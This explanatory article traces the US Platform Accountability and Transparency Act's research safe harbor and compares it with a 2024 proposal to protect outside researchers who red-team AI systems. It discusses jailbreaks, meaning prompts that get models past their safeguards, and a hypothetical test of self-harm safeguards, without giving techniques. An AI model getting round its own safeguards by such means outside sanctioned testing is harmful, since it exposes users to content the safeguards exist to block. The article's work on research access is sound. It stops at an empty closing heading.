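# The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act's research safe harbor as a model for access to AI systems

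## The bill and the legal risks it was written to remove

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA) is a bill in the United States Senate that would open the largest social media platforms to independent research. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, released a draft with two colleagues in December 2021. He has introduced the bill three times since, but Congress has never passed it.

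PATA would require platforms to give researchers the data they need for projects that a government body has approved, an arrangement called vetted access. It would also create a research safe harbor. A safe harbor is a rule or promise that protects people who meet stated conditions from lawsuits, prosecution or other penalties for a given act. PATA's version would cover anyone who collects platform data for journalism or research in the public interest, with or without government approval. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a similar protection for people who test AI systems, and PATA shows how Congress might write one into law.

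### How research becomes a legal problem

Anyone can study a newspaper by buying a copy, but researchers who study Facebook have to use it under the company's terms, which some ordinary research methods violate.

The conditions are the terms of service, the contract a user accepts when signing up. Suppose a journalist opens several temporary Facebook accounts with different names and biographies to learn how the company treats different kinds of people. Facebook's terms allowed each person only one account, with accurate details (First Amendment Coalition, 2018), so the company could ban the journalist and sue.

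A second risk comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against accessing a computer without authorization. It carries criminal penalties and lets private companies sue. Congress aimed it at hackers but never defined "authorization", which left room to argue that a person loses authorization by breaking a site's terms. A researcher who scrapes a site (uses a program to copy its posts) after the company has forbidden it might therefore face a CFAA claim. Techdirt's *Facebook Asked To Change Terms Of Service To Protect Journalists* described this worry for reporters, whose use of basic digital tools probably violated Facebook's terms.

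People in this field remember the case of Aaron Swartz, who downloaded a large number of articles from JSTOR, a digital library of academic journals, in breach of its terms. Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily recalls in *A Proposal for Researcher Access to Platform Data* that the CFAA charges against Swartz could have brought 35 years in prison and up to $1 million in fines. Swartz killed himself before the trial.

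Courts have since narrowed the CFAA. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not "exceed authorized access" merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. In 2022, a federal appeals court found that scraping public LinkedIn pages probably did not violate the CFAA. The law is less settled for data behind a login, particularly once a company has sent a letter ordering the researcher to stop. Scraping can also still breach a contract. Later in the LinkedIn case, the trial court found that the scraping company had breached LinkedIn's terms.

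Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. A researcher who breaks the encryption on a platform's mobile app to read the code that selects advertisements might violate it, even without distributing any copies. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, including one for good-faith security research. A study of ad selection would probably fall outside that exemption because its purpose is not to find security flaws.

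### Where the term comes from

Lawyers used the term "safe harbor" in other fields, such as securities law, long before researchers did. Computer security researchers adopted the term because they probe systems that belong to someone else. Many companies now publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out how outsiders may test their systems and when they may publish what they find. The "safe harbor" is the passage in which the company promises not to take legal action against anyone who follows the rules. Since 2020 the federal government has required its civilian agencies to publish policies with a similar commitment. Such a promise binds only whoever makes it, so a company's promise does not stop prosecutors, or another firm whose software the researcher touches, from taking legal action.

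The Justice Department dealt with part of that gap in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA charges over good-faith security research. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results primarily to make that kind of product or service safer. The policy is guidance and did not change the statute. A later administration can withdraw it, and defendants cannot enforce it in court. It does not bind state prosecutors, and companies can still sue under the CFAA or section 1201, or for breach of contract. Because it covers security research, it offers little to someone who studies political advertising or the spread of rumors.

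### Evidence that researchers were deterred

The best-known clash over political advertising research involved New York University's Ad Observatory. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them and its explanation of why they saw each one. According to Facebook's account in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy* (Clark, 2021), the company warned the team in the summer of 2020, before the extension launched, that the extension would violate its terms of service. In October it sent a formal letter giving the researchers 45 days to stop. In August 2021 it disabled the accounts, apps and pages of the project and its operators.

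Clark's argument was about privacy. He wrote that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and gathered data about people who had never installed it, and that the team had turned down a larger, privacy-protected set of election ad data. According to CJR's *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules*, the researchers replied that they had taken precautions against collecting users' names, ID numbers and friend lists, and that thousands of people had willingly installed the extension. The two sides disagreed about both what the extension collected and who had the right to collect it.

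Clark also linked the shutdown to a privacy order that Facebook had agreed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The agency objected within days in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (Levine, 2021). The letter said it was inaccurate to suggest that the order required Facebook's action, and noted that Facebook had since acknowledged this. The order allowed the company to make exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, took no position on the dispute itself, so his letter rebuts Facebook's legal justification but not its privacy complaint.

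Digiday's *Princeton researchers ditch Facebook political ad project* reported that a Princeton group gave up its own study after Facebook said the same order barred the company from negotiating over data access.

Facebook stopped the Ad Observatory's work without filing a lawsuit, because it controlled the researchers' accounts. Persily conceded that his proposed shield for scraping "would not solve the problem" the NYU team faced, although it would protect researchers in their position from a later claim for damages. The Ad Observatory needed protection from losing its accounts as well as from lawsuits.

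The evidence from X, formerly Twitter, is broader but more mixed. In February 2023 the company told researchers that it would end free academic access to its application programming interface (API), which lets software request data directly. One tool had supplied data on about 10 million tweets a month, and thousands of papers had used the free API, according to CJR's *What happened to academic research on Twitter* (2023). That September, at Reuters' request, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which defends outside study of technology companies, surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers.

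A Reuters story in The Japan Times (2023) reported that researchers had canceled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies. Digital Watch's *X policies challenge social media researchers* counts 104, with 30 projects canceled, 47 stalled and 27 moved to other platforms. Sheila Dang also reported for Reuters that a majority of respondents feared X would sue them over their findings or their use of data.

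The two findings support different remedies. Reuters tied the lost studies to the restrictions on data, and immunity from lawsuits would not have restored a feed that X had closed. The fear of being sued is a better argument for a safe harbor, but the survey gives no number of projects abandoned because of it. The figures are also self-reported and cannot give a rate for everyone who studies X. The coalition also has an interest in the matter, since its director, Brandi Geurkink, praises a researcher safe harbor in *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026).

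Still, the respondents' concerns had a basis. A few weeks before the survey, X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published reports on hate speech on the platform. The claims included breach of the terms of service and violation of the CFAA. X demanded tens of millions of dollars, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action*. A federal judge dismissed the case, finding that X had sued to punish the group for its criticism and perhaps to discourage others. A defendant who wins such a case still has to pay lawyers, and few university researchers have a budget for that.

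### Two campaigns behind one bill

The idea of protecting people who study platforms predates both episodes. On August 6, 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, wrote to Facebook on behalf of five journalists and researchers. It asked the company to add a safe harbor to its terms of service for investigations that respected users' privacy. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Knight Institute's Facebook 'safe harbor' proposal showcases need for comprehensive CFAA reform*, the proposal covered scraping and the use of test accounts. More than 200 researchers endorsed it in 2019. Facebook discussed the idea with the institute but, the institute says, rejected it. The institute later represented two of the NYU researchers, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, and backed legislation. The practical case for turning to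 Congress was that companies could refuse to grant a safe harbor themselves.

Persily had co-chaired Social Science One, an outside effort to persuade Facebook to share data voluntarily with academics, and he resigned in 2020 after what he called years of frustration. Hendrix (2021) reports in *Stanford Professor Proposes "Platform Transparency and Accountability Act"* that Facebook later admitted a significant mistake in data it had given to more than 100 researchers through the consortium. Persily published his draft law in October 2021, after disclosures by the whistleblower Frances Haugen had put Facebook's internal research in the news. He argued that the public should not have to wait for whistleblowers.

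Persily wanted researchers whom the company had not chosen to be able to study the same data that its own analysts use, in a secure setting. The FTC would run the program with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research. The data would stay at the company, because Persily feared that intelligence and police agencies would one day be tempted to use a government-run archive. The company would record the researchers' every keystroke, and each draft would go through a privacy review before publication.

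Persily limited this access to university researchers. Universities have ethics boards and can sign binding agreements, and he had in mind the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a university researcher mishandled Facebook users' data for a political consulting firm. He acknowledged that the limit excluded journalists and think tanks that had done some of the foundational work on platforms. His separate shield for scraping public data partly made up for this exclusion and overlapped with the Knight Institute's proposal.

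### The bill in the Senate

The Belfer Center's *Congress and Researcher Access to Social Media Data* recounts that Persily included his proposal with his testimony to a Senate committee on October 26, 2021. He then worked with Coons, the Republican Rob Portman and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar to turn it into a Senate draft, released that December (Hendrix, 2021, *Senators Propose Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*). The draft combined vetted access with protection for journalists and researchers. It also set a severe penalty for platforms that withheld data from an approved project. They could lose some of their immunity under Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what their users post.

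| Version | Date | Sponsor and cosponsors | Senate committee | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion draft | December 9, 2021 | Coons (D), Portman (R), Klobuchar (D) | No referral; a Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing in May 2022 | Led to S. 5339 |
| S. 5339 | December 21, 2022 | Coons; Portman, Klobuchar, Cassidy (R) | Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions | Lapsed January 3, 2023 |
| S. 1876 | June 8, 2023 | Coons; Cassidy, Klobuchar, Cornyn (R), Blumenthal (D), Romney (R) | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Lapsed January 2025 |
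| S. 3292 | December 1, 2025 | Coons; Cassidy; McCormick (R) from January 2026 | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | In committee as of about September 2026 |

The first formal version, the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2022), was introduced thirteen days before the end of that Congress, when unfinished bills expire.

In the spring of 2023, Coons filed PATA as an amendment to the STOP CSAM Act, a bill on child sexual abuse material, but withdrew it at a committee session on May 11. A month later he reintroduced PATA as a standalone bill. According to *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate* (Perrino, 2023), the changes were minor apart from the removal of the Section 230 penalty. This version had five cosponsors, the most of any version, including three Republicans, but ProPublica's *Platform Accountability and Transparency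 Act* page records no major action after the bill's referral to committee.

Tech Policy Press' *Push for Independent Research in Tech Accountability Legislation* reported that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had also filed nearly identical safe harbor language in the House, as an amendment to a broader privacy bill. Her amendment included the protection for collecting public information but not the rest of PATA, so at least one legislator thought the protection could work on its own.

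The current version, the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025), S. 3292, initially had only two supporters, Coons and the Republican Bill Cassidy. The bill-tracking service PolicyRisk's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* page lists David McCormick as a third supporter from January 8, 2026, and shows no roll-call votes. PolicySoup's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* page, from another tracker, listed the bill as still in committee in about September 2026. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law before then.

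## The two kinds of protection in the bill

The 2022 U.S. Senate bill, S. 5339, contains both vetted access and the research safe harbor, and the 2023 version kept most of its wording. Vetted access would give researchers data from inside the company, while the safe harbor covers only what a platform already shows its users.

### How vetted access works

Only the largest social media companies would have to take part. The bill covers services that exist mainly to let users interact with each other's content and to show them ads, and that have at least 50 million monthly users in the United States. The 2021 draft set the threshold at 25 million, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Chris Coons.

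An applicant must belong to a US university or nonprofit organization. The 2021 draft admitted only university researchers. Under the later text, a reporter at a nonprofit newsroom such as ProPublica might qualify, but one at a commercial newspaper would not. The bill excludes anyone affiliated with a law enforcement or intelligence agency. The project must be noncommercial, serve the public interest and study activity on a platform. It also needs approval from an institutional review board, which checks research on people for ethical problems, unless the rules for such boards exempt or exclude the project.

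The NSF then judges the application's scientific merit and, in consultation with the FTC, identifies the data the project needs. The platform has to provide only data that it can feasibly share without undue burden, that is proportionate to the project, and that the researcher cannot get elsewhere. No project can obtain private messages, biometric information such as fingerprints, or precise location data.

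The FTC reviews the privacy and security risks and sets the safeguards. It can require encryption, the removal of identifying details, or a secure room or virtual environment. Keystroke logging, which Persily wanted in every case, is optional. The FTC can also make researchers delete the data afterward, as long as they keep enough for someone else to repeat the study with the agencies' approval.

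A platform can appeal to the two agencies on three grounds: that it is unable to provide the data, that access would seriously endanger its security or its users' privacy, or that the safeguards are too weak. It cannot appeal on the grounds that the study looks badly designed or might embarrass the company.

Before publishing, the researcher must send the analysis to the FTC, which checks it for personal information and trade secrets. Under the 2021 draft, the platform would also have seen the analysis and could have objected, and either side could have appealed the outcome to a federal appeals court. S. 5339 removed the platform from this stage, but it set no deadline for the FTC's review and dropped the specific right of appeal.

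### The government's influence over research

This process gives the government considerable power over which studies go ahead. Presidential appointees lead both agencies, and an administration could reject research that it expected to embarrass its allies. The bill prohibits the agencies from rejecting applicants because of their political affiliation, race, sex or several other characteristics, and it requires the agencies to publish their criteria. But it does not prohibit them from rejecting a study because of its topic or likely findings, and "public interest" is vague enough to justify many refusals. The agencies' annual report to Congress would have to list approved projects but not rejected ones, so outsiders would struggle to detect bias.

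Section 3(e) adds to the problem by barring judicial review of decisions about whether a project qualifies. Without the bar, a platform with a large legal budget could hold up every approved study in court. But the bar also applies to a researcher whom the agencies turn down for political reasons. Such a researcher might still have a constitutional claim, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be explicit if it wants to bar review of such claims, but this would be an expensive way to challenge a rejection. Congress could instead let rejected applicants sue while barring suits by platforms, though the platforms would surely object to such a one-sided rule.

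The bar covers only the approval decision, so a researcher could probably still challenge the FTC's handling of a manuscript in court. That matters because courts are generally suspicious of any requirement to get the government's permission before publishing.

The bill is firmer about government access to the data itself. Section 3(f) bars government entities from seeking the data from a researcher who received it through the program. This partly answers Persily's worry about police and intelligence agencies.

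### Cutoffs, lawsuits and penalties

Section 4(b) lets a platform cut off an approved researcher only if it reasonably believes the researcher is breaking the project's privacy or security safeguards. The platform must also notify the FTC in writing, and the FTC must promptly determine whether the researcher broke them. The Ad Observatory team had no comparable recourse when Facebook disabled its accounts.

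The protection has gaps, though. A platform can end access before the FTC makes its decision. Section 4(f) also leaves it free to respond to security incidents, fraud and "malicious or deceptive activities", which a company could interpret broadly. Section 4(b) protects only the flow of data to an approved project, not the researcher's ordinary accounts on the platform. If a platform fails to provide all the required data, the researcher or their institution can ask a federal court to order it to comply, or petition the FTC to act.

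Section 4(d), headed "Safe harbor", protects the platform. Nobody may sue a platform solely for releasing data to an approved researcher if the platform has complied with the Act. This would make it harder for a company to resist sharing data by citing the risk of privacy lawsuits.

Approved researchers get no equivalent protection. The heading of section 5 is "Obligations and immunity for qualified researchers", but the section contains only obligations. Researchers may use the data only for the approved project, may not try to identify people in it, and may not give it to a third party for any reason. Even a negligent breach of the safeguards can lead to civil or criminal enforcement. The summary of the 2021 draft from Senator Chris Coons's office described both a safe harbor from legal liability and immunity for violations of a platform's terms of service. The immunity was later removed,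 but the heading was still there in 2023.

The omission probably matters little under the CFAA, since the program would authorize the researcher's access. It matters more for privacy claims. A user who objected to a study could try to sue the researcher, although section 4(d) would stop that user from suing the platform. The research safe harbor would not protect the researcher from such a suit, because it covers information that people collect on their own.

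The 2022 bill provided two main penalties for a platform that refused to cooperate. The FTC could seek a court order and a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, against researchers as well as platforms. The more serious penalty, in Section 8, was the loss of Section 230 immunity for content that users post. A platform would have lost this immunity in a lawsuit only if the FTC or a court had already issued a final order finding that it withheld data, and if the withholding was a "direct and substantial contributor" to the harm in that case. Parents suing over content that injured their child, for example, would have had to show that the missing research helped cause the injury.

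The section also contained a drafting error. It cited section 6(a) for the duty to share data, but in S. 5339 that duty is in section 4(a), and section 6 covers reports to Congress. The reference seems to be left over from the 2021 draft, which placed the platforms' obligations in section 6.

The 2023 U.S. Senate bill, S. 1876, dropped both the Section 230 clause and the separate $10,000 fine. A platform that withheld data would still be treated like a company that broke an FTC consumer protection rule. The penalty for knowingly breaking such a rule now exceeds $50,000 per violation, so dropping the smaller fine weakened the bill only slightly. Dropping the Section 230 clause mattered more because platforms had most reason to fear that penalty, even if few plaintiffs could have met its test.

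### The research safe harbor

Section 9 of the 2022 bill works without applications or approvals. It protects "any person" who collects information for a research or news-gathering project on a platform, under five conditions:

1. The person collects the information through a method that the section covers.
2. The project aims to tell the public about issues that matter to it.
3. The person uses the information only for that purpose and takes reasonable measures to protect users' privacy.
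4. Anyone who creates or uses research accounts takes reasonable measures to avoid misleading the platform's users.
5. The project does not materially burden the platform's technical operation.

The section covers three methods. The first is automated collection, including scraping, from the pages and screens that users see. The second is collecting data that users donate with their explicit consent, for instance through a browser extension like the Ad Observatory's. The third is using a research account, which a person creates and uses only for the project and keeps no longer than necessary for it.

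People could use these methods to gather public information, including posts visible only after logging in. They could also gather ads, the advertisers' names, and whatever the platform tells users about why they saw an ad.

Someone who meets the conditions faces no civil claims or criminal liability for collecting the data. The wording doesn't limit who can bring a case, so the protection would apply against platforms, users and prosecutors, and would cover breach of contract as well as violations of the CFAA. It covers only the collection, so a company could still sue over what a researcher publishes, for example for defamation.

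The FTC would have a year to write rules defining most of the key terms, including what counts as a reasonable privacy measure and a material burden. It could add kinds of information to the list, but it could not remove any of the three methods. These rules would give the government another way to influence research. An unsympathetic FTC could not veto a particular project, but it could make the privacy measures so demanding that few people could comply. Until the FTC issued the rules, researchers would be relying on undefined terms.

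Section 9 also leaves platforms free to block researchers. According to *The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, a one-page summary of the 2023 version from Senator Chris Coons' office, companies could still use any technical measure to stop the collection. The office's summary of the 2021 draft gave shutting down accounts as an example. Facebook could therefore have disabled the Ad Observatory's accounts even if this clause had been law. The research safe harbor gives researchers immunity without a right to access. Approved researchers have some protection against losing access, but they are not immune.

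### Why the protection covers anyone

The senators took section 9 almost word for word from a model bill by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In the institute's white paper *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research* (2022), Alex Abdo and colleagues explain that they wanted to protect projects that meet certain standards, whoever runs them, because people without formal credentials do much of the useful research on platforms.

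They also doubted that a law could define "researcher" or "journalist" well. If platforms or the government decided who qualified, they could exclude their critics, and a narrow legal definition might violate the First Amendment. Under the model bill, researchers would judge for themselves whether a project complied. If someone sued, a court would decide, and the researcher would have to prove that the project met the conditions. This approach keeps officials out of the decision, but a researcher with a good defense might still have to pay for a long court case.

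Facebook had rejected the institute's earlier request for a voluntary safe harbor, saying it could not tell good-faith uses of these tools from bad-faith ones. Abdo and colleagues accept that platforms have good reasons to ban scraping in general, since data brokers and intelligence services want the same information. But they argue that the law can distinguish between uses. Their example is HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which lets medical researchers use patients' records, sometimes without consent.

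HIPAA is a better precedent for vetted access than for section 9. Researchers who want to use identifiable health records without consent generally need a review board to approve a waiver first, but nobody would review a project under section 9 in advance. A person whose data leaked from a careless project might never learn who had collected it.

The bill gives users some protection. The FTC's rules would have to set out how researchers avoid collecting and keeping non-public information that readily identifies a user who has not consented. This responds to Facebook's privacy complaint about the NYU extension. The rules would also restrict publishing identifying data, with exceptions for advertisers and public figures. Platforms would report each year on whether the measures were working.

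The senators left out one of the institute's safeguards. The model bill would have denied protection to anyone who gave the information to a government entity or used it to help with government surveillance. Section 9 has no such clause, and the ban on government requests in section 3(f) applies only to vetted access. The condition that researchers use the information only to inform the public would probably stop them from volunteering it to the police, but it would not stop the police from obtaining a subpoena.

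### Studying the ads that teenagers see

Suppose a university psychologist wants to know how often a large video app shows teenagers ads for diet products. Section 10 of the 2022 bill might make part of the answer public. It would require platforms to maintain a searchable archive of ads, with the sponsor, the main targeting criteria, and the number of people reached in each group that the advertiser targeted. But if an advertiser targeted people interested in fitness, the archive would not have to show how many of the people reached were teenagers.

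The psychologist could apply for those figures through vetted access. If the NSF approved the application, the platform would have to provide records of which ads it showed to accounts registered to teenagers, but not their private messages or precise locations. The FTC might require the team to work in a secure environment and would check the paper before publication. The results could cover every teenage account on the app, but they would depend on the accuracy of the platform's records, including the ages users gave when they signed up.

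A newspaper reporter could start on the same question without asking permission, by creating several research accounts registered to imaginary 14-year-olds and using software to scroll through the app and save each ad. Section 9 requires the reporter to take care not to mislead other users, but it doesn't require the same care toward the platform. A false age would therefore not by itself forfeit the protection, though sending friend requests to real teenagers might.

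The reporter could also ask teenagers to install a browser extension that records the ads they see. The bill requires their explicit consent but has no rule on whether a 14-year-old can give it without a parent. The platform could detect and delete the research accounts, which would end that part of the study.

The reporter's sample would be small and might not resemble teenagers in general, but it wouldn't depend on the company's records. Abdo and colleagues cite NYU research that used data donated by volunteers to show that Facebook's public archive of political ads had missed tens of thousands of them. If the reporter's accounts kept receiving diet ads that were missing from the psychologist's data, the psychologist would have reason to question the data the platform had supplied.

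### A narrower safe harbor

The research safe harbor barely changed in the 2023 bill, where it became section 8. In 2025 Coons rewrote it as a U.S. Senate amendment to S. 1829, a bill against the sexual exploitation of children. The main differences are these:

| | S. 5339, section 9 (2022) | Coons amendment (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal action it bars | Any civil claim or criminal liability | Claims by the platform or its owner or operator |
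| Platforms it covers | At least 50 million monthly US users | Any public website or app that is mainly a forum for users' content |
| Information it covers | Public information, ads, and anything the FTC adds | Public information and ads, but no biometric or genetic data, obscene images, or intimate images known to be nonconsensual |
| Who writes the rules | FTC, within a year | Commerce Department, within 180 days |
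| Government demands for data | No specific protection | Researchers cannot be forced to hand over information about a person for an investigation of that person |

The amendment bars a narrower range of legal action, but it would apply to many more platforms. It would also reduce the risk of prosecution, because a person who met its conditions would not count as accessing a platform without authorization, which is the central issue in a CFAA case. Users could still sue a researcher who mishandled their data, which partly answers the privacy objection. Third parties could also sue. For example, a music company could accuse a researcher of bypassing a technical lock on its songs.

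This is probably a good trade for most researchers. The legal threats in the disputes over the Ad Observatory and the Center for Countering Digital Hate came from Facebook and X, and the amendment would still bar platforms from suing over collection that met its conditions.

The definition of public information is also more precise. It includes material behind a login or a paywall, but not posts that a user has limited to a specific audience, or that the platform limits by default. Instagram makes teenagers' accounts private by default, so a researcher could not rely on the amendment to collect their posts. The amendment would still cover the ads teenagers see, and it specifically allows research accounts that observe what a platform recommends to minors.

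Coons also limited the government's power to decide whose work qualifies for protection. The amendment defines journalism by the activity of gathering and reporting news, and it prohibits the Commerce Department from redefining "journalism" or "matters of public concern".

The current version of PATA, S. 3292, appears to follow this narrower approach. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the bill would protect journalists and researchers from platform lawsuits over collecting publicly available information, with the same exclusions for biometric data, genetic data and certain images. PolicySoup's summary also matches the amendment, mentioning automated collection and research accounts but not donated data. Neither summary addresses criminal liability, so it is less clear how far S. 3292 would protect researchers from prosecution.

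## The 2024 proposal for a safe harbor in AI testing

In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a paper by 23 researchers (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024), asked AI companies to promise that outsiders could test released AI systems without being sued or losing their accounts. The Knight Institute had sought a similar promise from Facebook in 2018. Red teaming means probing a system for flaws, for example by trying to make a chatbot write hate speech or explain how to build a weapon.

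Along with the paper, the authors released an open letter asking for "simple policy changes to protect good faith research". ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools* reported an early count of more than 300 signatories, including academics, journalists, artists and lawyers.

### Why the authors thought testers needed protection

A ban restricts an AI researcher more than a Facebook user, who can still see posts on the open web. As Longpre and colleagues point out, the leading AI models require an account, and their answers are visible only to the person who asked. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception because anyone could download it and test it on their own computer, so Meta could not stop the testing by suspending an account.

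"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. At all seven, breaking the usage policy also broke the terms of service. Much ordinary safety research broke both, including work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. No company offered a full legal safe harbor for research into how its models behave. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research, such as finding ways into other people's accounts. Cohere had no formal safe harbor, but it allowed deliberate attacks on its model if the tester reported any harmful output immediately.

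Researchers also knew little about how companies would enforce these rules. Only OpenAI and Anthropic described their enforcement in any detail, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process.

To the authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public interest research, with Midjourney doing so most often. The authors withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers cannot tell how many cases there were or what prompted them.

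The paper describes one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper. He had helped show that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

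Midjourney also changed its terms to warn users that if they knowingly infringed intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" describes this as a way to deter research into copyright. The clause covers infringement rather than testing, but a researcher who gets the model to reproduce a scene from a film may have made the kind of image the clause targets.

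There was less evidence of legal action, and the paper gives no example of an AI company suing a researcher. Its closest case is *The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

The authors' evidence of the effect on researchers came from informal conversations among themselves and with their colleagues. They described researchers being tempted to study less sensitive problems, such as text rather than images, and to share findings only with close contacts. They cautioned that the sample was skewed because everyone in it had chosen to do safety research. It excluded people who had stayed away for fear of legal trouble, so the conversations may understate the deterrent. The conversations could also overstate it, since someone who has lost an account has more reason to join a campaign about suspensions.

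### What companies would promise, and what researchers would owe

The legal safe harbor is a company's promise not to threaten or bring legal action over good-faith research. The technical safe harbor is a promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalize the accounts used for that research. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue can still close an account, as Facebook did with the Ad Observatory.

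The proposal bases its definition of "good-faith research" on the Justice Department's 2022 definition. It keeps the conditions on avoiding harm and improving safety, but extends the definition beyond security to cover attempts to produce any behavior that a company's usage policy normally prohibits.

Under the legal safe harbor, the company would:

- make no claim under DMCA section 1201 over bypassing technical protections on the systems covered;
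- treat the research as authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws;
- waive any terms that would prohibit the research, for that purpose only;
- make it known that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else takes legal action.

Under the technical safe harbor, the company would:

- not limit research because it might harm the company's interests;
- run a research access program with independent, transparent and timely review of proposals;
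- offer a transparent appeal when it restricts an account for alleged misuse;
- reinstate researchers whom it has penalized for good-faith work.

In return, researchers would have to follow the company's vulnerability disclosure policy. They would test only the systems it covers, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also avoid disrupting the service or invading anyone's privacy. If a flaw exposed another person's data, they would have to stop testing, report it immediately and delete their copies.

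The legal promise would cover only the company's civil claims. Generating certain images is a crime in some places, whatever the purpose, and no company can waive criminal liability. The authors recommended that governments protect responsible testing of this kind and acknowledged that a reliable guarantee might require a statute.

### Who decides what counts as good faith

The proposal's most important condition for the legal safe harbor was that the company must not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Anthropic and Meta had both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this. That discretion would let a company judge a researcher whose findings might embarrass it or cost it money, and even a researcher who had followed every rule could not be sure of legal protection.

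Under the proposal, a researcher could justify their actions in court by showing that they had followed the disclosure policy. Longpre and colleagues took this idea from the Knight Institute's white paper, which bases protection on how people behave rather than who they are. They argued that it would not help criminals, because merely claiming to be a researcher would not qualify someone for protection.

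That argument works better for protecting researchers from lawsuits than from account suspensions. A court can punish misuse afterward, but by then a malicious user may already have the instructions for a weapon. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" acknowledges that companies would struggle to distinguish researchers from attackers, and that someone might have to review an exemption in advance, or at least after a disputed suspension.

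### Two ways to protect accounts

In the version with advance review, companies would let trusted outside organizations decide who gets research access. A university, for example, would approve its own researchers and give them API keys, the codes that identify whose software is using a model. The company could trace any misuse to the university, which would be responsible for it. The proposal cites an earlier project in which the University of Michigan was the intermediary for independent research on Meta's user data.

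A company could choose only a few friendly partners, so the authors suggested that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal program that shares computing and other resources with researchers, help choose them. They wanted the network to include international universities and nonprofits.

For companies unwilling to give up that much control, the authors proposed an appeals process with public criteria and outcomes and, ideally, an independent reviewer. Companies would also have to answer applications for research access within a set time and explain their decisions. A company could still suspend a researcher, but others could see its reasons and put pressure on it.

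An appendix combines the two approaches. Suppose a linguist at a Nigerian university wants to test whether a chatbot's safeguards against self-harm advice work as well in Yoruba as in English. Before starting, she registers the study with the company, giving her API key, proof of her affiliation, the names of the investigators and a timeline. She also lists self-harm as a topic on which she expects to break the usage policy.

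Two weeks later, the company's monitoring software flags her account for dozens of requests about suicide. The company looks for a matching registration and could suspend her if it found none. Because she has registered, it checks whether she belongs to a recognized research institution, whether the violations fit her stated topic and dates, and whether there is any sign that she has broken the disclosure policy, for example by publishing a flaw without notice. If she had been asking about nerve agents, she would have failed the second check.

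She passes all three, so she would normally keep her account. But a company that still had concerns could suspend her if it gave her university or supervisor its reasons. She could then appeal, ideally to an impartial reviewer who would apply published criteria and decide within a fixed time, such as 30 days. The company could also ask the heads of her department whether they stood by the work. Even if she won, she might lose a month, and the company might have changed the model in the meantime, making her earlier results hard to compare with new ones.

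The affiliation check would exclude some of the people the authors wanted to protect. They wanted the list of institutions to include nonprofits such as EleutherAI and Masakhane, but an independent artist like Southen would probably fail the check. This version of the technical safe harbor would depend on credentials, unlike the legal safe harbor, which would cover anyone who followed the rules.

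### How the proposal relates to PATA

Like PATA's research safe harbor, the legal safe harbor for AI draws on the Knight Institute's white paper. Longpre and colleagues describe their legal protection as similar to the institute's proposal and do not present PATA as their model. They cite Persily's 2021 article only as one of several works on how platforms restrict research.

The technical safe harbor has no counterpart in PATA's section 9, which lets platforms keep blocking the people it protects from lawsuits. The version with advance review is closer to vetted access, since someone outside the company would approve the researcher. The NSF, which would judge applications under PATA, also launched NAIRR. But in the AI proposal, the researcher would get an account the company agrees not to close, rather than internal data.

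The largest difference is that the authors asked companies for voluntary promises, while PATA would impose legal duties on them. A company can make a promise without waiting for Congress, but it can also refuse, as Facebook did, or change its mind later. One argument for starting with promises, suggested in the *Safe harbor letter* from the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), a nonprofit to which one of the authors belongs, is that voluntary programs could lead to deeper changes by giving companies practice in turning reports of harm into fixes. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, three of the authors soon asked Congress to amend PATA as well (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024).

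### What companies did next

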